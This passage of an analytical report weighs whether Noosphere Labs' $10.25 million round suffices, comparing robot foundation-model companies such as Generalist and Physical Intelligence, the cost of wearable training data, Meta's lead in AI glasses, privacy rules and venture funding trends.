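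Trilogy led rounds of $10 million to $12 million for both Noosphere and Kanu AI, disclosed within two months of each other, although the companies' technology is very different. Kanu AI's software captures what employees know about their work and turns it into programs that run in their company's cloud, according to Cook (2026), in *Kanu AI emerges from stealth with $11.7M*. The size of Noosphere's round may reflect the size Trilogy prefers to lead as much as what either product will cost to develop, though two rounds are weak evidence of a preference.

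### General models for robots

Physical Intelligence and Enigma are trying to build models that can control many kinds of robot. A factory robot normally runs code that engineers write for one machine in one place. SiliconANGLE's *Enigma raises $71M to develop foundation models for robots* (2026) explains that even two identical arms need different code if they stand beside conveyor belts of different sizes. A general model would already have broad skills in handling objects, so a customer could adapt it to a new robot with a little data.

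The difficulty is getting the general knowledge in the first place. Developers of language models could start with the text on the internet, but there is no comparable store of data on how to move a robot's hand. Hsu (2026), in *Frontier Systems for the Physical World*, an essay published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes three ways round this:

- A vision-language-action model starts from a vision-language model, which already recognises objects, and learns to output motor commands.
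- A world action model starts from a model trained on large amounts of video, which has learned how objects fall and collide, and learns to choose actions.
- A model trained from scratch learns directly from recordings of people or robots handling objects.

None of these is cheap, and a model has to be very reliable before anyone will pay for it. Hsu gives the example of a robot that succeeds at each step 95% of the time and so completes a ten-step task only 60% of the time.

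Investors have valued such companies highly, sometimes despite little or no revenue. Physical Intelligence was discussing a valuation of about $20 billion, up from $11.5 billion earlier in the year, although Bloomberg's sources said it had no revenue (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*). Its competitor Skild AI, which reached a $14 billion valuation in January, said in September that its annualized sales exceeded $100 million. So general robot models do have customers, but the companies developing them have much more money than Noosphere Labs. Enigma's seed round was about seven times the size of Noosphere's, and Physical Intelligence is seeking about a hundred times what Noosphere raised.

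### Generalist's half a million hours

Generalist, a developer of general robot models, gets most of its data from wearable devices, which makes its method especially relevant to a founder who worked on wearables. Generalist's *GEN-1* describes a model released in April 2026 that the company trained from scratch on over half a million hours of physical activity. The base model's training data included no robot data and came from people doing millions of activities while wearing low-cost devices.

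*From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* describes the devices as "data hands", which are pincers rather than glasses. People wear them while doing manual tasks, and the pincers record small movements as well as images. Because people use their own arms, they work faster and more smoothly than someone steering a robot by remote control, which is the usual way to collect such data.

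Generalist then adapts the base model to a particular robot and task using about one hour of data from that robot. The company compared GEN-1 with its previous model, GEN-0, and with a version of GEN-0 not trained on human activity.

| Task | No training on human activity | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

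The first two columns are the best evidence that the recordings help, because the main difference between them is the training on human activity. GEN-1 also had more computing power, new algorithms and practice at the tasks themselves, so the results in the final column aren't due to the data alone. Generalist ran these tests itself, chose which tasks to show, and acknowledges that the model does not reach 99% on everything it has tried. A successor, GEN-1.5, can reproduce a task that a person demonstrates by hand, according to humanoid.guide, a robotics website.

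Half a million hours is about 250 years of full-time work, at 2,000 hours a year. A startup with $10.25 million could not pay for that at US wages. But Generalist's results are also somewhat encouraging for a small company, because adapting a trained base model to one more task takes very little data.

They also weaken the division between wearables and robots. If recordings of people can train robots, a company that collects them for an assistant could later use or sell them for robotics. In *Charting the Next Frontier With AI*, Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, writes that the technology that lets glasses understand their surroundings will also help robots do so, and that Meta set up a robotics laboratory in 2025. Glasses would supply different data from Generalist's pincers, however, because they record where a person looks and what happens in the room but can't measure how hard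 a hand grips.

### Narrower products

Nidus focuses on one job. Its robots prepare wires for wire harnesses, the bundles of cables and connectors that manufacturers install in cars, aircraft and tanks. Its staff, about a dozen people, guide robotic arms through the work thousands of times and use the recordings to train the model. In *Not Folding Towels at Holiday Inn*, Konrad (2026) describes tangling the wire the first time he tried it, which suggests why the job is worth automating.

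The four founders formed the company in March 2026 and spent the next few months visiting factories to choose a task. They are betting that Physical Intelligence, Skild AI and similar companies will struggle to meet the exact requirements of defence manufacturers. They plan to move on to other assembly work, including circuit boards.

A narrow product needs less data because it has to handle fewer situations. It is also easier to sell, since a customer can compare its cost with that of the workers who now do the job. But a general model may improve until it can do the same job without special training, and the company selling the narrow product would then lose its advantage.

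The two strategies can also support each other. In October, Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers, who can upload their own data, adapt a model and run it on their own robots. As Dina reports, the company argues that construction, surgery and warehouse automation each need "an entire company". On that view, the makers of general models will supply many small specialists, which won't have to pay for the original training. But the specialists will depend on a supplier that could raise its prices or compete with them.

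An assistant for glasses could be similarly narrow, helping only with furniture assembly or one kind of repair. The assistants tested in 2026 generally did better when they already knew the task and its steps, so a narrow product would avoid some of the hardest problems, including guessing what the wearer is trying to do.

### What training data might cost

WAGIBench's figures allow a rough estimate of the cost of recording such data. At $50 an hour, participants' pay for the benchmark's 264 recorded hours came to at least $13,200. Only 29 hours remained after quality checks and trimming, so each usable hour cost about $455.

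At that price, 10,000 usable hours would cost about $4.6 million, or 44% of what Noosphere Labs has raised. The calculation leaves out recruitment, recording devices, labelling, salaries and computing. It is an illustration, since the company has not said it plans to record anything.

The result depends heavily on which hours count as usable:

| Hours counted | Total in WAGIBench | Cost per hour | Cost of 10,000 hours | Share of $10.25 million |
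|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything recorded | 264 | $50 | $0.5 million | 5% |
| Recordings that passed quality checks | 155 | $85 | $0.9 million | 8% |
| Relevant moments only | 29 | $455 | $4.6 million | 44% |

A benchmark needs short clips with a clear right answer, so its makers discard most of what they film. A company training a model might keep much more. Uneventful footage would be valuable for training an assistant that decides when to speak, because it also has to learn when to stay silent. The middle row is probably the better guide to the cost of training footage, and 10,000 hours look affordable. Half a million hours, the size of Generalist's collection, would still cost about $43 million at the same rate.

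Salaries would probably cost more than data. If each employee cost $300,000 a year including taxes and benefits (an invented figure), paying a staff of twelve, about the size of Nidus's, would use up $10.25 million in a little under three years. If the company also spent $4.6 million on data, the rest would last about 19 months, not counting the cost of computing.

There are cheaper ways to get data. According to SiliconANGLE, Enigma has opened a website where the public can control more than 100 robots, and it will use the results to improve its controls. Starting from an existing model reduces the amount of data needed. Meta's V-JEPA model, for example, can adapt to a new robot with less than 100 hours of footage. A simulator can also produce examples without filming, which Hsu expects to lower costs greatly. Carlberg's research on fast simulation might help with this, though mainly for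 objects whose physics is well understood.

### Who sells AI glasses

Noosphere Labs could save a lot of money by writing software for glasses that people already own, most of which are Meta's. The research firm Omdia counted 8.7 million AI glasses shipped worldwide in 2025, 7.4 million of them by Meta, according to Cyprus Mail's *Global AI glasses shipments surge in 2025 as Meta dominates market* (2026). Omdia's *Global AI Glasses Shipments More Than Doubled in 1H26* (2026) reports that 4.2 million shipped in the first half of 2026, up 127% from a year earlier. Meta shipped 3.4 million of those, or 81.3%, according to EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026).

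Another research firm, Counterpoint, found much faster growth. *Global AI Glasses Shipments Surge 263% YoY in H1 2026* (Tang, 2026) reports that shipments more than tripled and that 96% of the glasses had no display. Meta made 94% of the glasses without a display, according to *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year* (Horne, 2026), so it made at least 90% of all AI glasses by this count.

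The two firms even seem to disagree about whether the market has recently grown or shrunk. Omdia's figures imply that fewer than 2 million glasses shipped in the first half of 2025 and almost 7 million in the second, so the 4.2 million in early 2026 would be a sharp fall after the holiday season. Counterpoint reports that shipments of glasses without displays rose 22% over the same period. The firms may define AI glasses differently, or Omdia may have revised its 2025 figures. The evidence for Meta's dominance is much stronger than the evidence for any particular growth rate.

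Sales growth for Ray-Ban Meta glasses slowed compared with earlier in the year, according to KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*. EssilorLuxottica, Meta's manufacturing partner and the maker of Ray-Ban and Oakley frames, reported wearables revenue of €486 million for the third quarter of 2026, up from €402 million a year before. That revenue includes its Nuance Audio hearing products as well as AI glasses.

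Meta also faces more competition. KSL reported in October that Google was due to launch glasses with its Gemini assistant by the end of 2026. The Chinese company Xiaomi already ranks second in the world, according to ChannelNews' *Global Smart Glasses Shipments Surge With Meta Dominating*. IDC (2026), a third research firm, expects new products from Google, Snap and Chinese makers to speed up adoption, and forecasts that companies will ship 13.6 million pairs of glasses without displays in 2026.

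### Building on another company's glasses

By writing software for existing glasses, a small company would mainly avoid having to design, manufacture or sell a device. Making even a simple pair of glasses means paying for parts, tooling and stock before the first sale, and $10.25 million would not cover much of that. The software could reach millions of people who have already bought the cameras and microphones.

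The choice would limit what the software could do. Almost all the glasses sold have no display, so an assistant would usually have to speak, and a badly timed spoken suggestion is more annoying than a small message at the edge of the wearer's vision. Few potential customers could see simulated objects in the room, which would be the most natural use of Carlberg's simulation research.

A bigger risk is that Meta, which makes the glasses, will offer the same assistant. Bosworth writes that Meta's AI will eventually be "a fully proactive helper", on a platform that anticipates needs and understands intentions. Carlberg's former team was working towards something similar. Meta can build the assistant into its own glasses, improve it with its own recordings, and decide how much access a competing startup's software gets to the camera, microphone and battery.

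More competition between makers would reduce that risk. IDC thinks Google's entry puts pressure on Meta to become a full platform instead of mainly selling hardware. If that happens, both companies may want outside developers, much as phone makers wanted apps. A startup could also write software that works on several brands of glasses, though it would have to support each one.

New privacy rules could affect any of these products. In October 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, recommended noticeable recording lights or sounds, limits on continuous recording, and blurring of bystanders. EconoTimes reports that Norway's government plans to propose a temporary ban on AI glasses in selected places such as parks, schools and museums, and that Australia's government has proposed restrictions in federal workplaces. Limits on continuous recording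 would be a particular problem for an assistant that relies on constant monitoring to detect when to help. A large company can afford to adapt its product to each country's rules more easily than a startup can.

### Whether a small first round is enough

A company that has not settled on a product gains little from raising $70 million. Founders raise money by selling shares, which are cheapest at the start, when the company has least to show. In Walker's figures, founders sold a median of 18% of the company in a seed round. Raising a moderate sum first lets founders test an idea and then sell shares at a higher price if it works.

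PitchBook warns that companies that raise money at very high early valuations must grow quickly to justify them or accept a lower valuation in their next round. It also notes that AI has made technology cheaper to build, because coding tools speed up development and startups can use someone else's foundation model. This argument is strong for a wearable assistant, because the larger models did much better on WAGIBench and a startup can rent one far more cheaply than it can train one.

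Renting also makes the product easier to copy, because competitors can rent the same models. Noosphere Labs would need something they lack, such as better data, a better design or loyal customers, and each of those takes money. It will also compete with much richer companies for the same researchers. According to PitchBook, deals of $100 million or more accounted for 87.5% of US venture money in the first half of 2026.

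$10.25 million looks like enough for a small team to build and test a narrow assistant on existing glasses, using rented models. It is too little to train a general robot model, as Generalist has, or to bring new glasses to a mass market. If Noosphere Labs wants to do either, this round can pay only for an early demonstration to help it raise more.

Raising more may be difficult. Walker reports that valuations are at record highs but startups are completing fewer rounds. He also describes an investor who posted that he had turned down a founder with $1.5 million in annual sales, rising to $5 million the next year, because that was no longer enough for a Series A. The investor deleted the post after criticism. Some companies do raise large sums with no sales, as Physical Intelligence has. The median Series A for software companies was $14.4 million. A round of that size would bring Noosphere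 Labs' total to about $25 million, roughly a third of what Enigma raised in its seed round.
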